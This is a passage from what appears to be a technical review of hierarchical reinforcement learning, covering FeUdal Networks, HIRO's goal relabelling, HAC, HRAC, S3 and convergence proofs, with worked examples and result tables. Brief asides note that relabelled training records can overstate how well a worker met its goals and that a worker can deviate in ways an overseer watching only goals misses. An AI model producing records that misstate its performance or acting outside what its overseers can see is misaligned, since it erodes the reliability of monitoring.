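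Another experiment tested whether what a manager learns stays useful when the worker's actions change. Vezhnevets and colleagues took agents trained with each action lasting four frames and trained them further with each action lasting one. They adjusted the discounts and made FuN's goal horizon and memory intervals four times as long. The transferred FuN beat a transferred flat agent and new agents of both kinds. Earlier training helped FuN on every game, but helped the flat agent only on *Ms. Pac-Man*. This is consistent with the idea that a manager's directions stay useful when the controls change. However, the worker's parameters were transferred too, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the manager.

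### What has happened on Montezuma's Revenge since

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports a mean score of 196,312, about 75 times FuN's 2,600. Its method runs many copies of the game with mostly random actions and keeps moving copies to the most promising states found so far, favouring high scores and then unfamiliar situations. A separate stage trains a policy from the best routes, and the method has no manager or worker. The search must be able to restore the game to an earlier state, which FuN did not need.

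Hierarchy is still useful on this game. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) introduces Wayfarer, an agent that learns from a single run of experience at a time, without restoring earlier states. Its median score over five runs was 5,108. A leading flat agent, DreamerV3, scored 2,524, and two older ones, Rainbow and IQN, scored 0. The human reference score is 4,753. Wayfarer trained for 50 million steps, a quarter of the 200 million by which FuN had solved the first room. The test rules differed, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

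Wayfarer's options learn from rewards based on the structure of the game, such as which areas are hard to reach from one another. Lintunen and Machado contrast this with FuN, which they group with methods that rely on the task reward and have nothing to learn from when it is rare. This criticism applies fully to FuN's manager, but the worker receives goal reward at every step, so it can learn to move consistently before the agent has scored a point. However, Klissarov and colleagues note that a manager with too little reward to learn from may set goals that do not help the worker progress.

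Wayfarer also hides the task reward from its options more strictly than FuN hides it from its worker. Only the top level receives the reward, and that level can choose single actions whenever no option suits the situation.

### Which parts of the design matter

Vezhnevets and colleagues removed or replaced parts of FuN to find out which ones it needed:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Train the goals through the worker's gradient, without a goal reward | Clearly lower scores |
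| Train the manager with an ordinary policy gradient | Clearly lower scores |
| Use points in the learned space as goals instead of directions | Clearly lower scores |
| Train the worker on the goal reward alone | Better than the three changes above, worse than the full system |
| Give the manager an ordinary LSTM | Learning fails almost completely |
| Cut the goal horizon from 10 steps to 1 | Lower scores, but a smaller loss than from the other changes |
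| Give a flat agent the dilated LSTM | Generally worse than both FuN and the ordinary flat agent |

The first of these comes closest to testing the paper's argument about gradients and meaning. But it both lets the gradient through and removes the goal reward, so either change could have caused the drop. It also measures only scores, which don't show whether a system's goals are meaningful.

The results for the flat agent with the dilated LSTM show that FuN's advantage did not come entirely from a better memory network, but the manager does depend on that network. Vezhnevets and colleagues suspect that the ordinary LSTM failed because it could not handle gradients passed back over so many steps.

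The result for a one-step horizon is the most surprising, because a manager that looks only one step ahead should lose most of its benefit if that benefit comes mainly from planning over longer stretches. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that having two separate learning problems helps even at this short range. Liu and Jing's much later experiment with one-step options also suggested this.

### Hidden and shared task reward in the same agent

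FuN's worker learns to maximise R + αRᴵ, where R is the task return and Rᴵ is the goal return. Vezhnevets and colleagues drew α at random between 0 and 1 for each run. Even a small α can matter a great deal when the task reward is rare. They capped each Atari reward at 1, and a worker that follows its goals perfectly receives α at every step. With α at 0.1, ten such steps give about as much reward as picking up the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

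In one version, the worker received only the goal reward, which strictly followed Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding. This version beat those with different goals or a different manager update, so the goals gave the worker much of what it needed to learn. But the full system beat it, so some task reward helped.

A likely reason is that FuN's goals omit a lot. A direction over ten steps may send the worker towards a ladder without accounting for an enemy that crosses its path or a prize within reach. The worker can learn about both from the task reward. Bacon and colleagues saw this weakness in separate rewards for workers, and sharing the task reward partly fixes it.

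The best value of α depends on the game. When Vezhnevets and colleagues varied α and kept the other settings fixed, scores on *Gravitar* and *Amidar* were higher at higher values, but on some other games the best value was below 1.

Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, cite FuN as evidence that some task reward helps the worker in practice. They say an advantage of their own feudal version of Q-learning is that a designer can easily add task reward to the worker's reward for approaching its goal.

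Because the worker shares the task reward, an overseer who monitors only the manager's goals cannot tell when the worker will depart from a goal to earn more of that reward.

Designers still mix task and goal rewards. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (Lei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a manager decides whether each order should go to a drone or a ground vehicle, and workers score the individual vehicles. The workers' reward has the same form as FuN's, the task reward plus α times a goal reward. The goal reward is positive when the order goes to the type of vehicle the manager favoured and negative otherwise. Removing the goal reward lowered performance in simulations based on orders from Shanghai and Chengdu. This supports adding a goal reward to a shared task reward, but Lei and colleagues did not try the goal reward alone, so they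 did not test whether the workers needed the task reward.

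## HIRO: goals as wanted states

FeUdal Networks uses *latent goals*, written in a code that the system learns. In 2018 Nachum and colleagues, then at Google Brain, introduced HIRO, which instead uses *raw-state goals*, consisting of the environment's own measurements. For a simulated robot, a goal might be to move five units along the x axis and straighten one leg.

HIRO stands for "hierarchical reinforcement learning with off-policy correction". The correction, the paper's other main idea, replaces the goals in records of old experience so that the manager can still learn from them after the worker has changed.

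### A target that stays in place

Every c steps the manager observes the state s and outputs a goal g, the change it wants. The target is therefore s + g. Because the goal is relative to the robot's current position, it has to change whenever the robot moves, or the target would move along with it. A fixed rule does this at every step between the manager's decisions:

g′ = s + g − s′

where s′ is the new state. The goal reward is minus the distance that remains:

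r = −‖s + g − s′‖

Suppose a worker stands at 0 on a line and receives the goal +5, so the target is at 5. It moves to 1. The goal becomes 0 + 5 − 1, or +4, and the reward is −4. If it then moves to 3, the goal becomes +2 and the reward is −2. If it overshoots to 6, the goal becomes −1, which points back towards the target, and the reward is −1.

The highest possible reward is 0, so the worker does best by reaching the target quickly and staying there. Unlike FeUdal Networks' cosine reward, this one depends on the worker's remaining distance from the target.

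HIRO's test robot is a four-legged "ant". The robot's goals cover the position of its body, the orientation of its torso and the angles of its joints, but not its speed. A goal can specify a change of up to 10 units in x and in y, but only half a unit in height. Each step lasts a tenth of a second in the simulation, so a goal horizon of ten steps lasts one second.

The worker learns from the goal reward alone, which is strict reward hiding. The final target is less well hidden, because the agent's observation in the navigation tasks includes the target's location, and by the paper's description both levels receive that observation. The worker may therefore have the target's coordinates, but it gets no reward for reaching the target unless the manager's goals lead there.

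### Why old records become false

Both levels learn with TD3, a standard off-policy method for continuous actions that trains on random samples of past experience stored in a replay buffer. Reusing old experience causes a problem for the manager but not for the worker.

Each of the worker's records contains a state, a goal, an action, a goal reward and the next state. These records stay accurate as the worker learns, because the same action in the same state still has the same effect on the robot.

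A manager's record contains the starting state, the goal, the task reward summed over c steps and the final state. The steps between those two states depended on the worker at the time. Suppose that c is 2 and that an early worker, given the goal +5 at state 0, takes two steps of 1. The manager records that +5 from 0 leads to 2. After more training, the worker covers half the remaining distance at each step, so the same goal takes it to 2.5 and then to 3.75. The record is no longer correct, although the environment has not changed.

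This is the non-stationarity that makes two-level systems hard to train. If the task reward is at 4, a manager that learns from the old record will underrate the goal +5. The manager may then stop issuing it, and so never collect the experience that would correct the mistake.

*SHIRO* (Watanabe, Strong and Eldar, 2022) proves a limit on how quickly this can happen. If an update changes the worker's action probabilities by at most ε in every state, the probabilities of where it ends up c steps later change by at most 2εc. With ε at 0.01 and c at 10, that is at most 0.2. A single small update therefore has a limited effect, but a replay buffer spans many updates. HIRO's buffer holds 200,000 manager records, one for every ten steps, and the worker updates at every step, so the oldest record can be two million worker updates old.

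One solution is to discard old records and learn on-policy, which requires far more interaction. Another is to wait for the worker to finish learning. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021) note in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* that, without some remedy, the manager cannot learn a stable policy until then.

### Relabelling the goal

HIRO keeps the old record and changes the goal in it. The new goal is the one most likely to make the present worker take the recorded actions. The procedure has four steps:

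1. Take a manager's record, together with the worker's states and actions during those c steps.
2. Collect ten candidate goals. One is the original goal, and one is the change in state that actually occurred. The other eight are random goals scattered around that change, with a standard deviation of 5 units in x and y.
3. For each candidate, go through the recorded states, updating the goal by the usual rule, and compute the action the present worker would choose in each. Add up the squared differences from the recorded actions. The smaller the sum, the more likely the present worker is to repeat those actions.
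4. Put the best candidate in place of the original goal and train the manager on the result.

In symbols, the best candidate g̃ maximises

log μ(a | s, g̃) = −½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖² + constant

where μ is the present worker's policy and the sum runs over the recorded steps.

In the example above, the recorded moves are 1 from position 0 and 1 from position 1. The present worker moves half of whatever distance its goal specifies. Four of the candidates might compare like this:

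| Candidate goal | Present worker's move at 0 | Present worker's move at 1 | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 (the original) | 2.5 | 2 | 3.25 |
| +4 (random) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| +2 (the actual change) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| +2.5 (random) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The winning goal is +2.5, so the manager learns that setting this goal at state 0 leads to state 2. The current worker would end at 1.875, so this is nearly right and much more accurate than the original record.

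The method is approximate because it tries only ten goals and tests the present worker in the states the old worker visited, although the present worker might soon have reached different ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* that these errors accumulate over the c steps. To reduce the errors, they use a learned model of the environment to predict where the present worker would go.

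Nachum and colleagues also tried importance weighting, the textbook correction, but it did not work well in their preliminary experiments. For each step, this method divides the probability of the recorded action under the present worker by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios together. The result is right on average but varies enormously. Ten ratios of 1.5 give a weight of about 58, and ten ratios of 0.5 give about 0.001.

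A simpler alternative, used in the Hierarchical Actor-Critic method, is to replace the goal with the state the worker actually reached, as if the worker had carried out its instructions perfectly. In the example, the new goal would be +2. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) explains why this does not work for every task. Two workers may reach the same place but collect task rewards of 1 and 10 on the way, and a record of the endpoint alone would not distinguish them.

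### Reading relabelled records

The manager issued a goal of +5 in the example but trains on +2.5. The worker fell 3 units short of the goal it was given, but someone who read the training data as a log of issued goals would conclude that it missed by only half a unit. Most candidate goals are close to what the worker actually did, so relabelled records will tend to make it look better at reaching its goals than it was.

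The states, actions and task reward in the record are still the ones that occurred, and the worker did receive +5 at the time. The new goal is only an estimate of what would produce the same behaviour now, and it can change again as the worker learns. An overseer can therefore use relabelled data to study what the robot did, but needs the original goals to study the manager's choices.

Not all software keeps the original goals. Liu and Jing keep them in the replay buffer and relabel each record when they use it for training. In 16 models they trained with relabelling, only 27.9% of the training inputs still had the original goal. These models used variants of their own method, which also relabels shorter parts of each record, so the share in HIRO may differ.

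They also see a drawback for learning. After relabelling, the manager learns directly about +2.5 but not about +5, the goal it chose. Their method, HTB, adds a second update that estimates the original goal's value under the current worker. It builds this estimate from single steps, which remain valid when the worker changes.

With that update in place, relabelling did not always help. In Liu and Jing's tests on reaching tasks, 60 of 64 configurations did better without it, and removing it raised one configuration's success rate from 32% to 96%. On two of the ant tasks described below, HTB's main configuration did better with relabelling, scoring 32.8% with it and 24.4% without it on one task, and 14.0% and 0.8% on the other.

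### Four tasks for a simulated ant

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on four tasks, each up to 500 steps long:

- In *Ant Gather*, the ant earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one for each bomb it touches.
- In *Ant Maze*, it has to get to the end of a U-shaped corridor.
- In *Ant Push*, a movable block stands between the ant and the target. An ant that heads straight for the target pushes the block into its own path. It has to go round to the left and push the block aside.
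- In *Ant Fall*, the target is across a chasm. The ant has to push a block into the gap and walk over it.

In the last three tasks, the task reward at each step is minus the distance to the target. This gives the manager plenty of feedback, but in *Push* and *Fall* it favours the direct route, which fails. A run counts as a success if the ant is within 5 units of the target at the final step.

The table gives the score for *Gather* and the success rate for the other tasks. The figures are for the best policy found in 10 million steps, averaged over ten runs, with standard errors.

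| Method | Gather | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 ± 1.49 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.07 |
| HIRO with learned goal representation | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| HIRO with FeUdal-style manager update | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.56 ± 0.39 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| HIRO with cosine goal reward | 0.85 ± 1.17 | 0.16 ± 0.33 | 0.06 ± 0.17 | 0.07 ± 0.22 |
| HIRO with all three changes | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
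| SNN4HRL | 1.92 ± 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VIME | 1.42 ± 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |

SNN4HRL first learns a set of movement skills and then trains a manager to switch between them. VIME is a flat method that adds a reward for exploring. Nachum and colleagues also adapted option-critic to these tasks but could not get reasonable results. They suspect that options trained only on the task reward have difficulty learning to walk.

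The paper labels the row with all three changes "FuN", but this version is only a partial re-implementation of FeUdal Networks. The original code was not available, so Nachum and colleagues added three of the four main features of FeUdal Networks to HIRO. They left out the dilated memory because the ant tasks do not require memory. They used only an analogue of the original manager's update, replacing each old goal with a random one close to the change that had occurred. The table shows that these features work badly inside HIRO on these tasks, but the original FeUdal Networks might have performed differently.

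### Raw-state and latent goals

The second row of the table compares the two kinds of goal most directly. Nachum and colleagues passed the observations through a small network and expressed the goals in its output, and the ant never succeeded at *Maze*, *Push* or *Fall*. They credit raw-state goals with giving the worker a strong learning signal from the start, before the manager has learned anything useful from the task reward.

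The same four researchers soon showed in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) that latent goals can work if the code is learned differently. They trained a second network that takes a starting state and the next c actions and predicts the code of the states that follow. Training moves the prediction closer to the codes of the states that did follow and away from those of random states. The code therefore has to keep information about whatever the agent's actions affect.

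They also proved a limit on how much such a code can cost. In the simplest case the manager sets a goal at every step. Suppose that for any action there is some goal that makes the worker produce almost the same next state, with probabilities that differ by at most ε. The best policy the manager can reach through its goals is then worse than the best policy overall by at most

2γ R ε / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ at 0.99 the limit is 19,800 Rε, but the values of two policies can never differ by more than 200 R, so it is informative only if ε is below about 1%.

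The experiments are more persuasive. The researchers compared each alternative with a manager whose goals were the agent's x and y coordinates, which they had picked by hand. Outside the simplest tasks, only the new code came close to matching that manager's performance. Codes trained end to end on the task reward mostly failed, as did using the whole raw observation as the goal.

HIRO's designers had used only the position readings as goals, not the whole observation. Read alongside that last failure, HIRO's success shows that raw measurements did well when a person had already selected the useful ones. The new code could sometimes make a similar selection by itself. When the ant had to push a small block through a maze, the code responded much more to the block's position than to the ant's. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* (2024) reported that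 a learned goal representation beat leading hierarchical methods.

A raw-state goal is easier for a person to read, but it does not always show where the worker will end up. The worker in the earlier example covers half the remaining distance at each of two steps, so it gets three quarters of the way. If task reward is highest when the worker ends up at 3, the manager should learn to issue +4. In the follow-up paper, Nachum and colleagues therefore treat a goal as an identifier for the behaviour it produces, rather than as a state for the worker to reach.

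### What happened when parts were removed

Nachum and colleagues also compared HIRO with four simpler or modified versions.

Without correction, the manager trained on its old records unchanged. This often worked quite well, but relabelling was clearly better on *Push* and *Fall*. Non-stationarity is therefore an obstacle on the harder tasks, though it does not always prevent learning.

In the version with a pre-trained worker, the worker practised on random goals for 2 million steps and then stopped learning, so the manager's records could no longer go out of date. This was the only version to beat HIRO on any task. It did better on *Gather*, where the ant needs much the same movements throughout, but worse on the harder navigation tasks, which need different movements at different stages. A frozen worker cannot learn new movements when the ant reaches a new part of the environment. Nachum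 and colleagues took the *Gather* result as a sign that their correction could still be improved.

*Random goals in the worker's records.* The system can put any goal into a worker's record and recompute the goal reward, which produces extra training data without collecting new experience. This sped up learning at first, but performance soon levelled off. The HIRO paper suggests this was probably because the worker had to learn to satisfy almost any conceivable goal instead of only those its manager sets.

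A flat agent made almost no progress. This shows that the hierarchy helped on these tasks, but not which part of it was responsible. Later experiments examined that question.

### Later methods

HIRO's results were a large advance in 2018, but several later methods have beaten it in direct comparisons. Watanabe and colleagues gave the manager a bonus for varying its goals, and their system began to succeed two to four times sooner than HIRO on *Maze*, *Push* and *Fall*. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals*, Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2025) generate goals with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Their system did better than HIRO and four of its successors over ten runs per task. They found that HIRO's manager often set goals the worker could not achieve, a weakness that several of those successors had tried to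 fix by restricting the manager to reachable goals.

Srivastava and Jerath's *S3* (2026) and Liu and Jing's test of HTB (2026) both compare success rates on the original tasks. *S3* rewards the manager for choosing goals with predictable outcomes.

| Task | HIRO, 2018 paper | HIRO, run by Srivastava and Jerath | S3 | HIRO, run by Liu and Jing | HTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 99% | 79.0% | 82.7% | – | – |
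| Push | 92% | 13.4% | 18.6% | 0% | 14.0% |
| Fall | 66% | 5.9% | 37.4% | 9.6% | 32.8% |

The clearest gains are on *Fall*. On *Push*, the difference between S3 and HIRO is well within the variation between runs, and Liu and Jing's five runs are consistent with no difference. Liu and Jing also tried HTB on an ant maze, but they give no HIRO result for it and trained for only 1 million steps, a tenth as many as on the other two tasks. Without relabelling, HTB's success rate on the maze was 73.8% with frequent rewards and 19.4% with rare ones.

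HIRO did far worse in both new comparisons than in the original paper, and on *Push* and *Fall* neither new method reached the 2018 figures. Differences in training and scoring explain some of this. The 2018 table uses the best policy found during training, whereas Liu and Jing scored the final policy. Srivastava and Jerath trained for 5 million steps instead of 10 million. Liu and Jing also say that their version of HIRO is not an exact reproduction. The new methods learned better than HIRO under the same conditions, but these figures don't establish how they would compare with the original system.

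Researchers still use HIRO's goal relabelling, although newer methods have beaten its scores. Wang, Wang and Pajarinen train their diffusion model on goals relabelled as in HIRO, and *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) uses the same relabelling to train a manager for robots that navigate mazes.

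## Reachable goals, deeper hierarchies and convergence proofs

HIRO's manager often sets goals that its worker cannot reach. Suppose a worker on a line moves at most 1 unit per step and has five steps for each goal. If the manager sets a goal of +20, the worker can get no further than 5. If the worker earns reward only on arrival, every action earns the same, so it learns nothing from the attempt. HIRO's distance reward avoids this, because 5 is closer to the target than 0. But if 5 is a good place to be, the manager learns to set +20 again, and +100 would work just as well, so the goal no longer describes where the worker will go.

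On an open line, the worker at least moves in the right direction. In a maze, a distant goal may lie behind a wall, and a worker that has practised only on nearby goals may behave erratically. An overseer who reads only the goal cannot tell that this may happen.

### Testing goals on the current worker

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which replaces a missed goal with the state the worker reached. The manager then learns as if its worker were already perfect, so its records stay valid while the worker improves. This is possible because the manager loses 1 point per decision until it reaches its own target, so only the state at the end of each decision matters, not the route.

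HAC also learns from attempts that miss the target. It copies the records of an attempt and replaces the target with a state the agent reached, so every attempt provides at least one example of success at every level.

Both kinds of hindsight leave out distant goals. The records include a state as a goal only if the worker reached it within the goal horizon, c. The manager can still choose any state, so its value network has to estimate the value of the other states without data. When Levy and colleagues trained agents on hindsight alone, the network gave high values to goals far out of reach, and the managers always learned to set those goals.

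HAC addresses this with *subgoal testing*. For 30% of goals, the levels below have to follow their current policies without the random variation they normally add to explore. If they miss the goal, HAC stores a record with the original goal and a value of −c. It keeps all values between −c and 0, so no goal can rank below a missed one.

Suppose c is 5. For a goal 12 steps away, the only records are failed tests, so its value falls towards −5. A goal three steps away that the worker can already reach passes its tests and keeps the value it gets from hindsight, perhaps −2. The worker may miss a goal four steps away now but reach it after more training. If nine hindsight records put that goal's value at −2 and one failed test puts it at −5, the network learns a value of about −2.3. The manager will prefer goals the worker can already reach, but it will still consider this one.

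Testing goals without random variation matters, as HAC performed much worse in a version that penalised every miss, including those caused by exploration. Levy and colleagues think the penalties led managers to set goals so close together that they had to learn longer sequences of them.

The two-level version of HAC clearly beat HIRO on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, moving a robot arm and walking an ant to a target. HIRO has no equivalent of HAC's changed targets, which help a lot when reward is rare, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of testing. The versions without proper testing are better evidence because everything else stayed the same.

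Subgoal tests also give an overseer useful records. When the worker misses an untested goal, the manager's training records contain only the state the worker reached, and only the worker's records contain the original goal. If the goal was being tested, the manager's records also include the original goal and the fact that the current worker could not reach it.

### Restricting the manager to nearby goals

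HAC lets the manager propose any goal and penalises some of the failures. In *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) instead discourage the manager from setting distant goals. They measure distance in steps because two points on either side of a wall can be close together but take a long time to travel between. The distance from s to s′ is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get there. In a deterministic task, the manager may choose only goals within distance c.

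Zhang and colleagues prove that this restriction does not lower the best achievable performance if the environment is deterministic and the worker is perfect. Suppose the best goal is 30 steps away and c is 10. After 10 steps, a perfect worker has reached some point on the shortest route to it. If the manager had set that point as the goal, the worker could have taken the same 10 actions, and the same reasoning gives every distant goal a substitute within c steps.

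When outcomes are partly random, the substitute may be less reliable. The proof then allows any goal the worker has some chance of reaching in c steps, and it measures the problem with a number, μ. Send a perfect worker towards a goal and note where it ends up after c steps. Then return it to the start and set that endpoint as its goal. The largest difference between the two procedures in the probability of ending in any given state is μ. Zhang and colleagues show that the restriction costs at most a sum of two terms, which simplifies to

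μ c R / (2(1 − γ)²)

where R is the largest reward per step and γ is the manager's discount factor. In a deterministic task μ is 0, so the cost is 0 as well. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 5,000 μcR, but no two policies can differ by more than 100 cR. The result is therefore informative only if μ is below 2%.

The proof also requires that the agent can reach any state from any other. Srivastava and Jerath point out that a wrong push in *Ant Push* or *Ant Fall* can make the target permanently unreachable, so these tasks break that condition within a run. The assumption of a perfect worker fails in every system that is still learning. For example, a worker that always stops short may need a goal beyond where the manager wants it to end up.

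In practice, the method (HRAC) has to estimate distances. It keeps a table of the states the agent has visited and marks two as neighbours if the agent has ever travelled from one to the other within c steps. It then trains a network to place neighbours close together and other pairs far apart, and penalises the manager in proportion to

max(d/c − 1, 0)

where d is the estimated distance to the goal. With c at 10, a goal 15 steps away has a penalty of 0.5 before weighting, and one 8 steps away has none. The manager can still set a distant goal if it expects enough reward, so the proofs describe a stricter system than the one Zhang and colleagues trained.

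The table is also incomplete early in training, because a wandering agent may take 40 steps between places that are only 10 steps apart. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the first version of this work, tested the distance network separately. After a random agent had explored a simple environment for 20,000 steps, the network predicted adjacency more accurately than a rival method trained on the same data.

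Zhang and colleagues report that the constraint clearly improved leading hierarchical methods on grid worlds and on ant and robot-arm tasks. Srivastava and Jerath's later comparison is less favourable. HRAC succeeded 83.2% of the time on *Ant Maze*, which was not clearly better than HIRO. On *Ant Push* it averaged 18.0% over five runs, with a standard error of 18.0 points. The mean and standard error can be equal only if four runs had no successes, so HRAC succeeded about 90% of the time in the remaining run. On *Ant Fall* it failed every time.

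### Avoiding goals with uncertain outcomes

A reachable goal can still be a poor choice. Srivastava and Jerath give the example of a narrow doorway and a nearby hallway junction. The worker can reach both, but it will reach the junction more reliably. Their system, S3, adds to HRAC a preference for goals the worker can reach reliably.

S3 trains a network on records of the starting state, the goal and the state c steps later. For any new goal, the network predicts the possible endpoints as a mixture of bell curves. A mixture can represent two separate outcomes, such as a block dropping into the gap or jamming at the edge. A single bell curve would peak at the average of the two, which never occurs. S3 then sums the variances of the predicted endpoint's coordinates to get a single measure of spread.

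In the pseudocode, the manager's extra reward for a goal is

β × (spread of the previous goal − spread of this goal)

where β is a weight. With β at 0.1, moving from a goal with a spread of 4 to one with a spread of 1 earns an extra 0.3. Over a whole run, the extra rewards cancel except for the first and last terms, and Srivastava and Jerath rely on this to argue that S3 does not change which policy is best. The cancellation is not exact if the manager discounts later rewards, because the pseudocode leaves out the discount factor that appears in their theory. If the argument does hold, S3 can help a manager learn faster but cannot make a fully trained one more cautious than the task reward justifies.

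S3 is built on HRAC, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the extra reward fairly well. On *Ant Fall*, the success rate rose from 0% to 37.4%, with a standard error of 5.4 points. The two did not clearly differ on *Ant Push* or *Ant Maze*. Srivastava and Jerath expected little benefit in the maze, where walking is already predictable.

One danger is that the most predictable goal may be to stay still, but plots from *Ant Push* suggest that this did not happen. As training went on, the predicted endpoints moved towards the goals and away from the area where a push would permanently block the route. S3 still failed most of its attempts at this task.

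Srivastava and Jerath also tried goal horizons from 5 to 100 steps in the maze. Ten worked best and 20 was comparable, but learning became unstable at 50 and above.

### Goals at three or more scales

Reachable goals matter even more when there are several levels, because a goal that fails near the top disrupts every level below it. In HAC's three-level ant, the top level sets a state for the middle level to reach, the middle level sets a nearer one for the bottom level, and the bottom level controls the joints. Each level has up to c attempts to reach its goal. If c is 10, the three levels can cover 1,000 steps (10 × 10 × 10), and no level has to learn a sequence of more than 10 decisions. With two levels, c would have to be about 32 to cover the same number of steps.

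HAC trains all its levels at once because each level learns from hindsight as if the levels below it were already competent. In Dayan and Hinton's system, the upper levels largely had to wait for the lower ones to learn.

Agents with three levels beat agents with two on every task Levy and colleagues tried, and two-level agents beat a flat agent, even though the flat agent also trained with changed targets. The results are averages over 50 runs for the grid worlds and at least seven for the simulated robots. All these tasks involve reaching a particular state, which suits HAC's reward. Every level receives the full state, so the gains don't come from hiding detail from managers.

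In *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning*, Marzi, Khehra and Cini (2023) divide control by body part. Their two-legged Walker has a worker for each limb, sub-managers for groups of limbs such as a leg, and one manager at the top. Summaries of the state pass upwards and latent goals pass downwards, and no level has access to the state summaries of the levels above it. As in FeUdal Networks, a worker's goal reward depends on whether its limb's state changes in the direction of the goal.

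Each level has its own policy and trains separately on its own reward, using an evolutionary method that tries 64 sets of parameters at a time and moves towards the better ones. Marzi and colleagues added the task reward at every level because a middle level trained on goal reward alone can settle into poor behaviour. They gave up strict reward hiding but kept much of the information hiding.

On Walker, the full three-level system scored higher than both a two-level version and a three-level version trained jointly on the task reward alone. A three-level version without goal reward did about as well as the two-level one, so adding a third level was not enough by itself. Each result comes from four runs. Three levels did not help on Hopper, a one-legged robot. A flat network that controlled the whole body did better than the feudal system on Hopper and no better on the other three robots.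 The feudal system's advantage was clearest over other designs that control each limb separately.

Holding goals for longer also helped on a task where the system had to sort the nodes of a network into communities. When the manager changed its goals every 10 steps and the sub-managers changed theirs every five, scores with six communities of 40 nodes ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 over four runs, where 1 is a perfect match. When both changed their goals at every step, the scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.79. Even with goals held for longer, results were erratic on an easier version with two communities, where scores over four runs ranged from 0.01 to 1.

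### Why the two levels must learn at different speeds

These experiments show that managers and workers can learn together, but do not prove that they always will. Each level's learning changes the other's problem, so in principle the two could keep adapting to each other without ever converging.

Carvalho, Melo and Santos ruled this out for Q-learning in 2023, under certain conditions. According to AIhub, they first showed that the manager's problem changes smoothly as the worker's policy changes. They then proved that Q-learning converges in a changing environment as long as the environment settles down, which means the manager can settle once the worker does.

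Manenti and Iannelli let the influence run both ways. In the closest earlier proof they discuss, the worker's problem did not depend on the manager's policy, and the time allowed for a goal was random and could be arbitrarily long. In their version, the manager sets a goal g every c steps and updates its table by

Q(s, g) ← Q(s, g) + β [ R + γᶜ max Q(s′, g′) − Q(s, g) ]

where R is the discounted task reward over those c steps. The worker uses ordinary Q-learning with step size α, and its state includes the current goal and the time since the manager set it. They prove that, with probability 1, both tables converge to the optimal values and never grow without limit. The main conditions are:

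- Rewards have a limit, and there are finitely many states, actions and goals.
- Both levels learn only from experience their current policies produce. Those policies must also change smoothly with the Q-values, which rules out standard ε-greedy exploration because a tiny change in value can switch the preferred action.
- Each level tries every option in every state infinitely often, but chooses the best-looking one more and more consistently.
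- Both step sizes shrink, slowly enough for learning to continue and fast enough for random errors to average out. The ratio β/α must also shrink to zero.

The last condition addresses non-stationarity. If the manager learns much more slowly than the worker, its policy stays almost constant while the worker learns, so the worker has time to find its best response. The manager is therefore always learning with a worker that has already adapted. In Manenti and Iannelli's experiments, β is about 1/56 of α after a million updates and 1/140 after a hundred million.

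In tests on a small grid of rooms, a larger β sped up learning at first, but one that was too large kept the system from reaching the best policy, as the theory predicts. Giving the worker some task reward also sped up convergence. After the target moved, an agent trained on the old one needed 6,816 episodes to converge, compared with 8,620 for a new agent, which is the kind of reuse Dayan and Hinton had expected.

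"Optimal" here means only that each level maximizes its own reward given the other's policy, which is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that the pair will match the best flat policy, although the pair did so in the grid. If the designers reward the worker for the wrong thing, the system can still converge to bad behaviour. The worker's return also includes rewards earned after its current goal, so it has an incentive to finish wherever the manager's next goal will be easy. An overseer who checks goals one at a time could miss this.

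The theorem does not cover large neural networks. HIRO, for example, has continuous states and learns from old experience, which violates two of the conditions. Manenti and Iannelli cite an extension of the earlier proof to deep networks, but it assumes that the features the network learns will stabilize. Their own result gives no estimate of how long convergence takes. It gives people who train large systems a sound reason to let the worker learn faster, but it does not guarantee that those systems will converge.

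### The cost of leaving detail out of goals

Convergence proofs take the set of goals as given. If a goal specifies only an ant's position, the manager cannot ask it to arrive facing a block, and no amount of training will change that. Nachum and colleagues extended their limit on the cost of such omissions from goals set at every step to a horizon of c steps. With their weights worked out, the best manager restricted to these goals falls short of one that can choose any c-step behaviour by at most

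2γ R ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ))

ε is the worst-case gap between a desired behaviour and the closest behaviour that any goal can produce. The gap is the difference between the probabilities of the states that the two behaviours lead to, averaged over the c steps with more weight on the final step. With γ at 0.99 and c at 10, the final step has about 91% of the weight, so ε depends mostly on where the worker ends up.

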